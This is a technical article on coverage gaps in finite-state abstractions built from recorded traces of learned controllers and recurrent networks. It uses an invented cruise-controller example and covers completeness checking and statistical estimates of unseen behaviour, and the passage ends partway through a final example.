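# Coverage gaps in state abstractions built from the observed behaviour of learned systems

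## How a finite-state abstraction is built from recorded behaviour

A finite-state abstraction is a simplified model of a system, made up of a limited number of states and the transitions between them. Each abstract state stands for a set of real states that the model treats as the same. Engineers have long drawn such models of hand-written software. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built them for learned systems, meaning controllers and sequence models whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. A learned system has no specification to draw from, so researchers build the abstraction from recordings of the system in operation.

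### Controllers, hidden states and traces

A controller repeatedly takes measurements and picks an action. For instance, a car's cruise controller uses the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead to set the throttle and brakes. In a learned controller, a neural network picks the action. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its actions score well.

The latest measurement is often not enough to go on. A car standing behind a lorry gets the same sensor readings after two seconds as after two minutes, and a controller that should treat the two cases differently needs some memory. A recurrent network has one, in the form of a list of numbers called the hidden state, which the network updates at every step and passes on to the next. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, a work on testing speech recognition, write a single step as

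$$(s_{i+1},\, y_i) = f(s_i,\, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $y_i$ the output, $s_i$ the hidden state and $f$ the trained network. The hidden state usually starts as a row of zeros. A trace is the record of one run: its inputs, hidden states or outputs, in order.

During a run, the hidden state often stays in one region for a while before moving to another. A regime is such a region, where the system follows one stable pattern of behaviour, whether or not anyone has named it. A mode is a regime that an operator or a model treats as a unit with its own rules, such as a phone's airplane mode. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) says that users need to know a mode's goals and priorities, how the system turns inputs into outputs in that mode, and what makes the system leave it.

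### Why engineers want a smaller machine

Strictly speaking, a trained recurrent network is already a finite-state machine, because computers store numbers with limited precision and so the hidden state can take only finitely many values. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) points out that this machine is prohibitively large. The speech recogniser that Du and colleagues studied has a hidden state of 2,048 64-bit numbers, which allows up to $2^{131{,}072}$ bit patterns, too many for a person to read in a diagram or a program to search exhaustively.

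A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a finite machine, can search an abstraction with a handful of states for a path to something bad and print the path if it finds one. An abstraction this small can also go into a manual or a training course, so that operators can learn what the system will do next.

Operators need this because they act on a mental model of the system, and that model may be wrong. Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks the system is in a different mode from its actual one and so applies the wrong rules. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) traces mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, using the Boeing 777 autopilot as its example.

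An older case shows how a state machine helps. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) retells a flight from a NASA simulator study. The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet, and the captain armed the function that stops the climb at the chosen altitude. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode. Because the altitude function was no longer armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500.

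Rushby modelled the autopilot's mode logic as a machine with two variables, added a third for what a pilot might reasonably expect, and had a program try the possible sequences of events. It found one in which the machine's behaviour differed from the pilot's expectation. Rushby deliberately let the machine accept some physically impossible orders of events. Properties of the form "this never happens" can still be checked on such a model, because it includes all of the real system's behaviour, so any flaw absent from the model is also absent from the real system.

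That argument works only if the model contains everything the system can do. Rushby could aim for this because engineers design and document autopilot modes, though Rushby did not claim that the model accurately represented the real autopilot. Engineers do not specify a learned system's behaviour in this way, so its model has to come from another source.

### Recording, dividing and counting

The common method starts by running the system and storing its hidden state at every step. Du and colleagues ran Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, on a random fifth of its training data and recorded about 44 million state vectors, containing about 90 billion numbers in total. They note that the quality of the recordings depends largely on the inputs, and they consider training data ideal because it best reflects what the network has learned.

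Vectors with 2,048 entries are hard to sort into regions, so the next step reduces the number of entries. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the points vary most. Du and colleagues kept the top three, so each hidden state becomes a point in three-dimensional space. They then divided each axis into $m$ equal intervals between the lowest and highest recorded values. This gives a grid of $m^3$ boxes, and the boxes that contain recorded points become the abstract states.

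Choosing how fine to make the grid takes judgement. The recordings occupied 553 of 1,000 boxes with 10 intervals per axis, and 263,106 of a million with 100 intervals. The finer grid was much better at telling similar inputs apart, but it left about three quarters of its boxes empty, compared with under half for the coarse grid. The grid does not show whether an empty box is one the network can never enter or one it has not entered yet.

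The last step is counting. Wherever a recorded run steps from box $A$ to box $B$, the model gets an arrow from $A$ to $B$. The arrow's probability under an input $x$ is a plain fraction:

$$\Pr_x(A \to B) = \frac{\text{recorded steps from } A \text{ to } B \text{ under } x}{\text{all recorded steps out of } A \text{ under } x}$$

Here $x$ is also a box, because Du and colleagues group similar inputs the same way they group states. They then defined coverage criteria on the grid, which score a test set by the boxes and arrows it exercises.

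A model of this kind contains more than the recordings do. If one run went from $A$ to $B$ and another from $B$ to $C$, the model has the path $A$, $B$, $C$, even if no run took it. Du and colleagues therefore call it an over-approximation, but it over-approximates only the observed traces. Rushby's argument requires an over-approximation of the system itself, which is a much stronger condition.

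Many researchers group the hidden states into clusters of nearby points instead of using a grid. They usually want a deterministic machine, with exactly one successor for each state and input, but in the recordings the same input often leads from one cluster to two different ones. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), the usual remedy with randomly sampled inputs is to count the conflicting transitions and keep the most frequent. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses a typical version as its baseline, with 20 clusters and a majority vote for each transition. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) instead split a cluster in two if two conflicting transitions both occur more often than a set threshold. They delete a conflicting transition that stays under the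 threshold, so a rare transition can appear in the recordings but be missing from the model.

### Two other routes

The recipe above builds a model without changing the network. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, changed the network itself. They first recorded hidden states and input features from networks that play Atari games. They then used these recordings to train quantised bottlenecks, small networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through units limited to the values −1, 0 and +1. They inserted the bottlenecks into the game-playing network, so that its memory could only take discrete values, and retrained the combined network if it played worse than before. Finally, they ran it again, recorded every observed transition in a table, and merged equivalent states. The result is a Moore machine, a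 state machine in which each state has one fixed action.

For Pong, one run of the procedure reduced a machine with 373 states and 372 distinct observations to one with 3 states and 10 observations, which scored the same as the original network. In the machine's diagram, a given observation always leads to the same state, whatever came before. The Pong player therefore does not use its memory, which is hard to see from watching the game.

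Breakout went less well, with the original network scoring 773 and the quantised versions only 377 to 423 after retraining. The player has to press the fire button once the first board is clear, and the quantised network never did, so the game timed out. Koul and colleagues blame poor reconstruction of rare situations, although they had added random actions to their recording runs to make the data more varied. The scores fell in the quantised network, before any Moore machine was extracted from it, and the finished machines kept the lower scores.

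In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network, sample its decisions as pairs of observation and action, and fit a finite-state controller to the samples without using the network's hidden states. The controller has a few memory nodes, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for moving between nodes. It is designed for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are decision problems in which the controller sees only part of the situation. In the hidden-model variant, the controller also does not know which of several such problems it faces.

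One of the two fitting methods, an existing algorithm called Alergia, arranges the samples in a tree of histories and merges branches whose futures do not differ statistically. The other trains a second network to copy the original, with its memory limited to a preset number of nodes. It then feeds the second network every combination of node and observation to read off the controller's full table. On one problem with about 158,000 possible observations, three nodes were enough, giving close to half a million combinations. The second network supplies an answer for each of them, including any the samples never contained.

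A model checker can then compute exactly how well the controller performs. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, three-node controllers scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.61 for the networks they imitate and 0.40 for a leading conventional solver. These guarantees cover the extracted controller, not the network. They are sufficient when the controller replaces the network, but if an engineer keeps the network running and uses the controller to explain it, a missing state makes the explanation false.

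### An invented example: the cruise controller

Engineers wrote down the modes of ordinary cruise control. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the standard for adaptive cruise control, defines a speed control state, a following state and, for systems that work down to standstill, a hold state. According to Mazda's driver instructions, *Stop Hold Control*, a car in hold resumes following by itself if the vehicle ahead moves off within three seconds. After a longer stop, the driver must press a button or the accelerator.

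Suppose engineers have a learned cruise controller, for which nobody defined any modes, and recordings of it driving in flowing traffic. They group its hidden states into three abstract states, which they name cruise (keep the set speed), follow (keep a distance to the car ahead) and brake (slow down hard, and stop if necessary). The controller also has a fourth regime, hold. Once the car has stood still for about thirty seconds, the controller keeps it stopped until the driver presses a pedal. It may have learned this from simulated traffic jams during training, which nobody recorded. The longest standstill in the engineers' recordings lasts two seconds, so hold never appears in them.

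Here are four recorded runs of ten seconds each, with one letter per second for cruise, follow or brake:

- Run 1: C C C C F F F F C C
- Run 2: C C F F F B B F F F
- Run 3: F F F B B B F F C C
- Run 4: C C C F F B B F F C

Each run has nine steps from one second to the next, 36 in all. To keep the table small, it pools all inputs:

| From | To cruise | To follow | To brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
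| Cruise | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Follow | 3 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Brake | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The abstraction is then a chain, cruise – follow – brake, with arrows in both directions between neighbours and a loop on each state. From brake, the controller stays in brake with probability 4/7 and returns to follow with probability 3/7. The abstraction has no row or column for hold, and no arrow from cruise to brake, although a car that cuts in sharply might well produce one.

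A driver who learns the system from this diagram will expect the car to drive off whenever the traffic does. After a long stop it will not, and the driver then faces a mode that is missing from the diagram. The driver could not predict this from the counts. According to the table, the chance that the controller stays in brake for another thirty seconds is $(4/7)^{30}$, or about one in twenty million, but any real traffic jam can produce such a stop.

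The shrinking step can make this problem worse. Suppose one direction in the hidden state tracks how long the car has been standing. It hardly varies in these recordings, so principal component analysis would probably discard it, and a later recording of hold could be assigned to the same box as brake.

Researchers handle the unrecorded part in different ways. Papazov and colleagues join hidden states that lie close together and leave every unobserved transition undefined. One of their extracted graphs stopped changing after 23 recorded runs, but to apply their proofs about the graph to the network, they have to assume that no further run would change the graph. Ginn and colleagues think training examples alone are very unlikely to show every possible transition, so they also generate artificial inputs and record the network on those. In their second method, Hudák and colleagues use a trained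 network to fill in the whole table. In all these models, every state and transition comes either from the recordings or from a rule for generalising them.

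## What a coverage gap is

The cruise-controller diagram accepts the sequence cruise, follow, brake, because there is an arrow for each step, but it rules out cruise, brake, because no arrow joins the two. An abstraction's language is the set of all sequences it accepts. The abstraction has a coverage gap if the real system can produce a sequence outside that language.

Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021), in *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, supply a notation for this. Let $X$ be the variables that engineers observe, $S$ the system and $M$ the abstraction. $\mathrm{Traces}_X(S)$ is the set of all sequences of values of $X$ that the system can produce, whether or not anyone has recorded them, and $L(M)$ is the abstraction's language. There is no gap if

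$$\mathrm{Traces}_X(S) \subseteq L(M)$$

and there is a gap if even one of the system's traces lies outside $L(M)$. This condition is called trace inclusion. *Compositional schedulability analysis of real-time actor-based systems* describes it as a usual notion of correctness between a system and its specification. In that setting, a trace outside the language is a fault in the system. For an abstraction built from recordings, the same trace is a fault in the model.

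### Four kinds of gap

The diagram has no state for hold, so it does not accept the trace of a car that enters hold in a traffic jam.

A coverage gap can be a missing transition between states the diagram already has. Suppose the controller goes straight from cruise to brake when another car cuts in sharply, but in every recording it passed through follow first. The diagram then has no direct transition from cruise to brake, and a driver who trusts it will expect at least a second of following before any hard braking.

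**Merged regimes.** If the abstraction puts hold's hidden states in the same box as brake's, it records a minute in a traffic jam as sixty seconds of brake. The diagram accepts this because brake has a transition back to itself. But from brake the car drives off with the traffic, while from hold it waits for a pedal press. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when two real states share an abstract state, a policy that sees only the abstract state cannot distinguish them.

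Whether merging breaks trace inclusion depends on the type of machine. In a deterministic machine, if the input "the car ahead moves off" leads to follow, a car that stays put produces a trace outside the language. A non-deterministic machine can keep both successors and so allow everything the controller does. But because it allows a car in hold either to stay put or to drive off by itself, a driver can't use it to predict which will happen.

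**An unrecorded variable.** Suppose the engineers log speed, distance and hidden state but not the driver's pedals. Even with hundreds of traffic jams in the log, the car would seem to leave hold at random moments. Because trace inclusion covers only the logged variables $X$, an abstraction could satisfy it and contain hold and all its arrows without showing that the pedals matter.

How the abstraction is built partly determines which kind of gap appears. With a grid, a hidden state from a new regime can fall into an empty box, where engineers can notice it. With clusters, the usual rule assigns each new point to the nearest existing cluster, so states from a new regime always get an existing label.

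### Spurious behaviour, low accuracy and poor generalisation

Spurious behaviour, the reverse of a coverage gap, is behaviour that the abstraction accepts but the system never produces. The cruise diagram accepts a car that alternates between follow and brake every second for an hour, which the real controller may never do. An abstraction can have both faults, and this one probably does. A gap can easily be removed by making the abstraction accept more. A machine with a single state and a loop that accepts every observation has no coverage gap, but it is useless because it rules nothing out.

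A coverage gap is also different from low average accuracy, because an average weights each behaviour by how often it occurs. If a car spends one second in 10,000 in hold, a diagram with no hold state can still be 99.99% accurate. Extraction methods often aim for this kind of average agreement, as Hudák and colleagues do when they fit controllers to a network's sampled decisions. A good match on the samples is little evidence of a match on behaviour that the samples lack.

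A coverage gap also differs from a failure to generalise, in which the learned system behaves badly in conditions unlike its training. Hold may be good behaviour, and its absence is a fault only in the diagram. Conversely, a controller that brakes hard for the shadow of a bridge has generalised badly, but there is no gap if the diagram includes that behaviour.

Whether a model has a coverage gap depends on which system it is meant to describe. In the Breakout example from the previous section, the machine that Koul and colleagues extracted accurately describes the quantised network, which never pressed the fire button after the first board, but it has a gap as a model of the original network.

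### Why accepting every recording is not enough

Let $T$ be the set of recorded traces. The usual construction guarantees that $T \subseteq L(M)$, and $T \subseteq \mathrm{Traces}_X(S)$ holds because the system produced the recordings. Neither inclusion implies that $L(M)$ contains the system's other traces.

Recombining recorded steps does not remove the coverage gap. If runs may start in cruise or follow, as the four recorded runs did, the diagram accepts 5,741 different ten-second sequences, but none of them contains hold or goes straight from cruise to brake.

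Researchers have to start from a system's equations to over-approximate the system itself. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts with boxes of possible initial states and repeatedly applies a function that returns boxes covering everywhere the system could go next. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compute bounds on the controller's output and the system's motion together, and prove that the bounds contain every reachable state.

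One standard problem for such tools involves a neural cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the report of an annual verification competition. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the tools try to prove that the distance stays safe for the next five seconds. A proof covers a range of starting positions and speeds, including ones that nobody simulated. But the network has no memory, and the proof covers only five seconds, so it would not cover a regime that begins after thirty seconds at a standstill.

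### A test for completeness

Jeppu and colleagues combine the two approaches. They build an automaton from recordings, then check it against the system's code. In their automata, each arrow carries a predicate, which is a true-or-false statement about the observed variables, such as "speed is zero". For each abstract state they extract a condition:

$$v_t \models p_{\text{in}} \ \text{ and } \ (v_t, v_{t+1}) \in R \ \Longrightarrow\ v_{t+1} \models p_{\text{out}} \ \text{ for some outgoing arrow}$$

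Here $v_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $R$ is the set of steps the system can take, and $\models$ means "satisfies". If an observation could have led into this state, then whatever the system does next must match an arrow out of it. This must hold for every incoming arrow. A similar condition covers the first step.

The cruise diagram gives four conditions:

| Place in the diagram | What the next second must be | Does it hold? |
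|---|---|---|
| Start | Cruise or follow | Yes |
| Cruise | Cruise or follow | No: a car may cut in |
| Follow | Cruise, follow or brake | Yes |
| Brake | Follow or brake | No: a long stop leads to hold |

The score $\alpha$ is the fraction of conditions that hold, here 2/4 or 0.5. It does not measure how much of the car's driving the diagram covers. A broken condition counts the same whether the missing behaviour occurs daily or once in a decade, so anyone who wants a probability needs a statistical estimate.

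If $\alpha = 1$, trace inclusion follows for runs of any length, even though each condition describes a single step. Suppose every condition holds but some trace of the system lies outside the language. Following that trace through the automaton as far as possible leads to a state where no outgoing arrow matches the next observation. The previous observation matched an arrow into that state, and the system did take the next step, so the state's condition is false. If no arrow matches even the first observation, the start condition is false. Both cases contradict the assumption that every condition holds.

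To check a condition, Jeppu and colleagues wrap the system's C code in a short function. The function assumes an observation that matches an incoming arrow, runs the code for one step and asserts that the result matches an outgoing arrow. The model checker CBMC then searches for values that break the assertion. It may find some that the system can never reach from its initial state, so a second check tries to prove them unreachable. If that check is inconclusive, Jeppu and colleagues treat the violation as real. This can add spurious behaviour to the model but cannot remove real behaviour. They turn each accepted violation into a new trace and rebuild the automaton from the larger set of traces, which is a form of refinement by counterexample.

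So $\alpha = 1$ proves that there is no coverage gap, but a lower score may be a false alarm. Two automata in the experiments matched every transition of the original design but scored below 1 because time ran out before the program had ruled out all the unreachable violations.

### Random inputs against the test

The experiments used the 28 suitable controllers among 51 examples in the documentation of Stateflow, a tool for drawing control logic as state charts. Jeppu and colleagues generated C code from each, recorded 50 traces of 50 steps with random inputs, and ran their method for up to ten hours. Some examples contain several state machines, which they modelled one at a time. Most took under an hour and reached $\alpha = 1$.

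For comparison, they ran each controller on a million random inputs and built a model from those recordings alone. The model-building program crashed on seven of the machines. Half of the remaining models had $\alpha$ below 1. Two of the controllers came out as follows:

| Controller | States, with the test | α | Time | States, random inputs only | α | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 5 | 1 | 3,678 s | 4 | 0.2 | 38 s |
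| Traffic light | 7 | 1 | 89 s | 9 | 0.7 | 124 s |

The transmission's logic depends on how long a condition has lasted. Random inputs rarely keep a condition steady for long, which is probably why a million of them were not enough. Hold would be hard to find for the same reason, since it needs thirty seconds of standstill. In the traffic light example, the incomplete model has two more states than the complete one, so a model's size is a poor guide to its completeness.

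The method did not always do better than random inputs. On a controller with many memory and array operations, the model checker was so slow that after ten hours the automaton had a single state and $\alpha = 0$, compared with $\alpha = 0.7$ for random inputs.

### What would have to change for a neural network

The test needs source code and a model checker that can reason about it. The reachability check also needs a limit on the number of steps to examine, which Jeppu and colleagues supplied for each example. People designed these controllers by hand, as charts with named states, so a small automaton that matched each one existed. Nobody knows in advance whether a learned controller has a small matching automaton.

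The form of the conditions would carry over. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the usual safety property of a network $f$ as

$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \Longrightarrow f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}$$

For a completeness condition, $D_{\text{in}}$ would be one box of hidden states together with the possible inputs, and $D_{\text{out}}$ would be all the boxes that have an arrow from it.

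The tools are a bigger problem. Manino and colleagues ran eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Verifiers made for neural networks do much better. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner of the latest annual contest, alpha-beta-CROWN, is built on a library that supports recurrent networks, but they still call neural-network verification an open problem.

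Many of these verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Manino and colleagues cite SoftSign, a function used in some networks, which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value drops slightly when the input rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A proof that $\alpha = 1$ for the ideal network might therefore not hold for the network running in the car.

Memory also makes the check harder. False alarms would be common, because the check would start from any hidden state in a box and the network may never enter most of them. To dismiss these alarms, engineers would have to work out which hidden states the network can reach. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even over-approximated reachable sets become intractable as runs get longer. The controller's next input also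 depends on the car and the traffic, so the check needs a model of both. Akinwande and colleagues report that the best tools for this combined problem do not yet handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

### Gaps that minimisation creates

A machine can also lose distinctions after extraction, when researchers merge its states to make it smaller. A table of observed transitions can have blank cells where no transition was observed. Koul and colleagues built such a table and minimised it with a 1959 method for tables with blanks. Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines*, explain that such methods can merge two states if some way of filling the blanks makes them behave alike. The smaller machine is compatible with the original but not equivalent to it.

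This makes sense in circuit design, where a blank means that the designer will accept anything, but in a table built from recordings it means that nobody has seen what happens. Suppose a cruise-controller table has one state for short stops and another for long stops, both with the action "brake", and in the recordings the car ahead moves off only after short stops. The long-stop row then has a blank for that event. The minimiser can copy the entry from the short-stop row and merge the two states. In the resulting machine, the controlled car drives off after a long stop, which is wrong. The merge also removes the blank that might have alerted an engineer to the problem.

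*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) examines how minimisation changes finite-state machines extracted from game-playing networks. One Pong machine shrank from 384 states to 4 and kept its perfect score of 21, but it merged situations that look quite different to a person. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score also stayed the same, but one state of a nine-state machine covers both moments when a ghost is very close and moments when no ghost threatens the player.

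These games were deterministic, so a machine that repeated the recorded moves would meet the same situations and might never need a blank cell. But Lunar Lander, a simulated landing, varies from run to run, and one machine's score there fell from 204.9 to 147 when minimisation cut it from 1,389 states to 19. The smaller machine should agree with the larger one on every recorded transition, so wrongly filled blanks are a likely cause, though chance differences between test runs may explain part of the drop.

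Danesh and colleagues prefer to leave the machine unminimised and simplify only the drawing, for example by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. They also tried removing branches one at a time, keeping each removal if the score held up. In all seven Atari games they could remove every branch, which left a fixed list of moves that doesn't depend on the screen. Removing the branches deletes behaviour that the network has, and the unchanged score is evidence only for the deterministic version of the game. In Atari games with randomness, the state sequences from different episodes overlapped somewhat, but most states appeared in only one episode.

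## Estimating how much behaviour has not been seen

For most neural networks, engineers cannot prove that an abstraction is complete, but they can estimate how often behaviour missing from it will occur. Unseen mass is the probability that the next run contains behaviour absent from all recorded runs. To estimate it, engineers must assume that the runs are independent and that the next run comes from the same distribution as the recordings. If conditions change after the recording, the figures in this section no longer hold. 10,000 seconds of a single drive count as only one run, because the seconds are not independent of each other.

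Here the unit of behaviour is a transition between abstract states. The cruise diagram rejects any run that begins in a state, or contains a transition, that appears in no recording. The unseen mass for such a diagram is therefore the probability that it rejects the next run.

The estimate depends on how the abstraction labels states. If it has merged the "hold" state into "brake", nothing the system does in a traffic jam counts as new, and the methods below will miss "hold".

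### Counting what happened once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate unseen mass from the recordings alone. Their method counts how many of the $n$ recorded runs contain a transition that appears in no other recorded run. Each of these runs would have shown something new to someone who had seen only the others, so the share of such runs estimates the chance that another run will contain a transition not yet recorded.

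The algebra is simplest if each run shows exactly one item, which is item $i$ with probability $p_i$. The next run shows an unseen item if it shows some $i$ that all $n$ earlier runs missed, so the expected unseen mass is

$$E[U_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

Let $f_1$ be the number of items that occur exactly once. Item $i$ does so with probability $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and therefore

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1} = E[U_{n-1}]$$

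The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass, the total probability of items not yet seen, is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of items seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of sampled runs. On average, it equals the unseen mass after $n-1$ runs, which exceeds the unseen mass after $n$ runs by less than $1/n$.

Suppose engineers have 10,000 runs, and 12 transitions each occur in only one of them. The estimated probability that the next run contains an unseen transition is 12/10,000 = 0.0012, or about one run in 830. But a run contains many transitions, so several of the 12 may come from the same run. If all 12 did, only one run in 10,000 would contain a transition not seen in any other run, and 0.0012 would be too high.

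The four recorded cruise runs show how the estimate can mislead. Every transition in the diagram occurs in at least three of them, so $f_1 = 0$ and the estimated unseen mass is zero. Yet the diagram is missing the hold state and the transition from cruise to brake. Four runs are far too few, but a reader can't tell that from the estimate alone.

### Testing a frozen abstraction on fresh runs

A simpler method gives an upper limit. Engineers stop changing the abstraction, record $n$ new runs and check whether it accepts all of them. If the true probability of a rejected run is $p$, the chance that none of the $n$ runs is rejected is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence:

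$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. With 10,000 clean runs the bound is 0.0003, and engineers need about three million clean runs to get it below one in a million. With four clean runs, the exact formula gives 0.53, so four runs can establish very little.

The bound needs no assumption about how many transitions exist or how rare they are, but the abstraction must stay fixed during the test. If engineers add a missing transition after the abstraction rejects a run, the repaired abstraction fits that run by construction, and they have to restart the test with new recordings. The test runs therefore cannot also be used to improve the abstraction. The Good-Turing estimate uses every run both to build the abstraction and to measure what it misses, but it is only an estimate, while $3/n$ is an upper limit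 with a stated confidence.

### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which one program feeds generated inputs to another to try to make it fail. Each input corresponds to a captured animal, and the path the input takes through the code corresponds to the animal's species.

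In the main example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image library for a week. The first two estimated rows below are Böhme's, and the last one follows from the counts:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated unseen mass | 0.000007 | 0.0000008 |
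| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

AFL displays only the time since the last new path. Discovery slowed tenfold between the 12-hour and 24-hour marks, but this time fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds, which would suggest that discovery had sped up. The Good-Turing estimate is much steadier. It also puts an upper limit on the risk of an undiscovered bug. If no input has crashed the program so far, any input that does must take an unseen path, so the chance that the next input crashes it is at most the unseen mass.

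The last row answers a harder question, namely how many paths exist. It uses an ecologists' formula called Chao1, where $S$ is the number of species found, $f_1$ the number seen once and $f_2$ the number seen twice:

$$\hat S = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Ecologists designed Chao1 as a lower bound, because the data cannot rule out a large number of extremely rare species. A thousand more paths with a combined probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly leave every count in the table unchanged. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. The 12-hour estimate was too high for a lower bound, well above the final estimate of 5,408.

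AFL breaks the assumption that each input comes from the same distribution. It keeps inputs that reached a new path and generates variants of them, so the distribution changes during the campaign. In one of Böhme's later runs on the same library, the count stayed near 2,000 paths for about 65 hours and then jumped to 2,500. Engineers who steer a learned system towards interesting situations while recording will have the same problem.

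Böhme also ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs, treating the total estimated at 100 hours as the true value. The estimated total came within 10% of that value in the first 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. Because the true value was itself an estimate, this result partly shows that the estimator's earlier and later outputs agree. On an XML parser, where discovery never levelled off, AFL had found 7,656 paths after 100 hours and 10,846 after 800.

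A better test needs large programs whose reachable code is known in advance. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan such a test in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, but the paper reports no results. They intend to generate 100 parsers of about 100,000 lines each, including some code that no input can reach, and compare the results of 12 estimators with the known amount of reachable code. They also plan to test the estimators' consistency on 32 real programs by changing the blocks of fuzzing time used for the estimates. A reliable estimator should give about the same total whether the blocks last 5, 15 or 60 minutes.

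Such estimators may well be unreliable for state abstractions. Liyanage and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and others, which applied them to a related problem in software testing and found them unreliable when the size of the sampling unit changed. For an abstraction, it is therefore safer to estimate the probability that the next run will show something new than the number of missing states or transitions. The number is much harder to estimate because very rare states and transitions add to it but barely affect the probability.

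### Abstractions that come with a bound

Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, build the bound into the abstraction. They consider a deterministic system with unknown equations and a random starting state. At each step the system emits one of finitely many outputs, such as the label of the region it is in. They record $N$ runs of $H$ outputs each and extract every sequence of $\ell$ consecutive outputs from each run. Each distinct sequence becomes an abstract state.

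The transitions follow what Coppola and colleagues call the domino rule, under which one sequence can lead to another if the two overlap in all but one output. With $\ell = 3$, the cruise sequence C F F can lead to F F C or F F B, because both begin with F F. If a sequence appears only at the end of a recording, it has no observed successor, so they add every continuation that the rule permits to ensure that the machine always has a next state.

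With $\ell = 2$, this construction allows the same steps as the cruise diagram, but with $\ell = 3$ it is stricter. None of the four recorded runs contains F B F, so the machine rejects a run in which the car brakes for a single second between two spells of following. Longer sequences remove spurious behaviour in this way, but they also make the next run more likely to contain a sequence not seen before.

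Since the rule fixes the transitions, a run can only fall outside the abstraction if it contains an unseen sequence. Coppola and colleagues bound the probability of that with scenario theory, a branch of statistics about decisions based on random samples:

$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr(\text{a new run shows an unseen sequence}) \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1-\beta$$

The inner probability is over the next run, and the outer one is over the $N$ recorded runs, which might be unrepresentative by chance. The unseen mass is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$.

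The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on $N$, $\beta$ and $s$, the smallest number of recorded runs that together contain every sequence seen. Suppose three runs out of 10,000 are enough. Those three alone would give the same abstraction, so the other 9,997 are much like fresh runs that contained no new sequences. A small $s$ therefore gives a tight bound, although $\varepsilon$ has to allow for the three runs having been chosen after all the runs were recorded.

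One of their tests uses a learned controller, an agent trained to reach a target in a 10-by-10 area while avoiding obstacles. They recorded 10,000 runs of 40 steps. With $\ell = 27$ the recordings contained only 27 different sequences, and three runs were enough to cover them all. In the abstraction, the agent always reached the target safely. With $\beta = 10^{-12}$ the bound is $\varepsilon = 0.00406$, so the agent reaches the target and avoids the obstacles in at least 99.59% of runs of that length. The agent's only outputs were "free space", "obstacle" and "target", which are enough to check this property but would not distinguish two regimes that both occur in free space.

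### Why the length of a run matters

Coppola and colleagues use a one-dimensional system to show what the bound leaves out. The state $x$ is a number between 0 and 1. It halves at every step until it falls to a small threshold $\lambda$ or below, and then jumps back up:

$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 x_k & \text{if } x_k > \lambda \\ \tfrac12 x_k + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x_k \le \lambda \end{cases}$$

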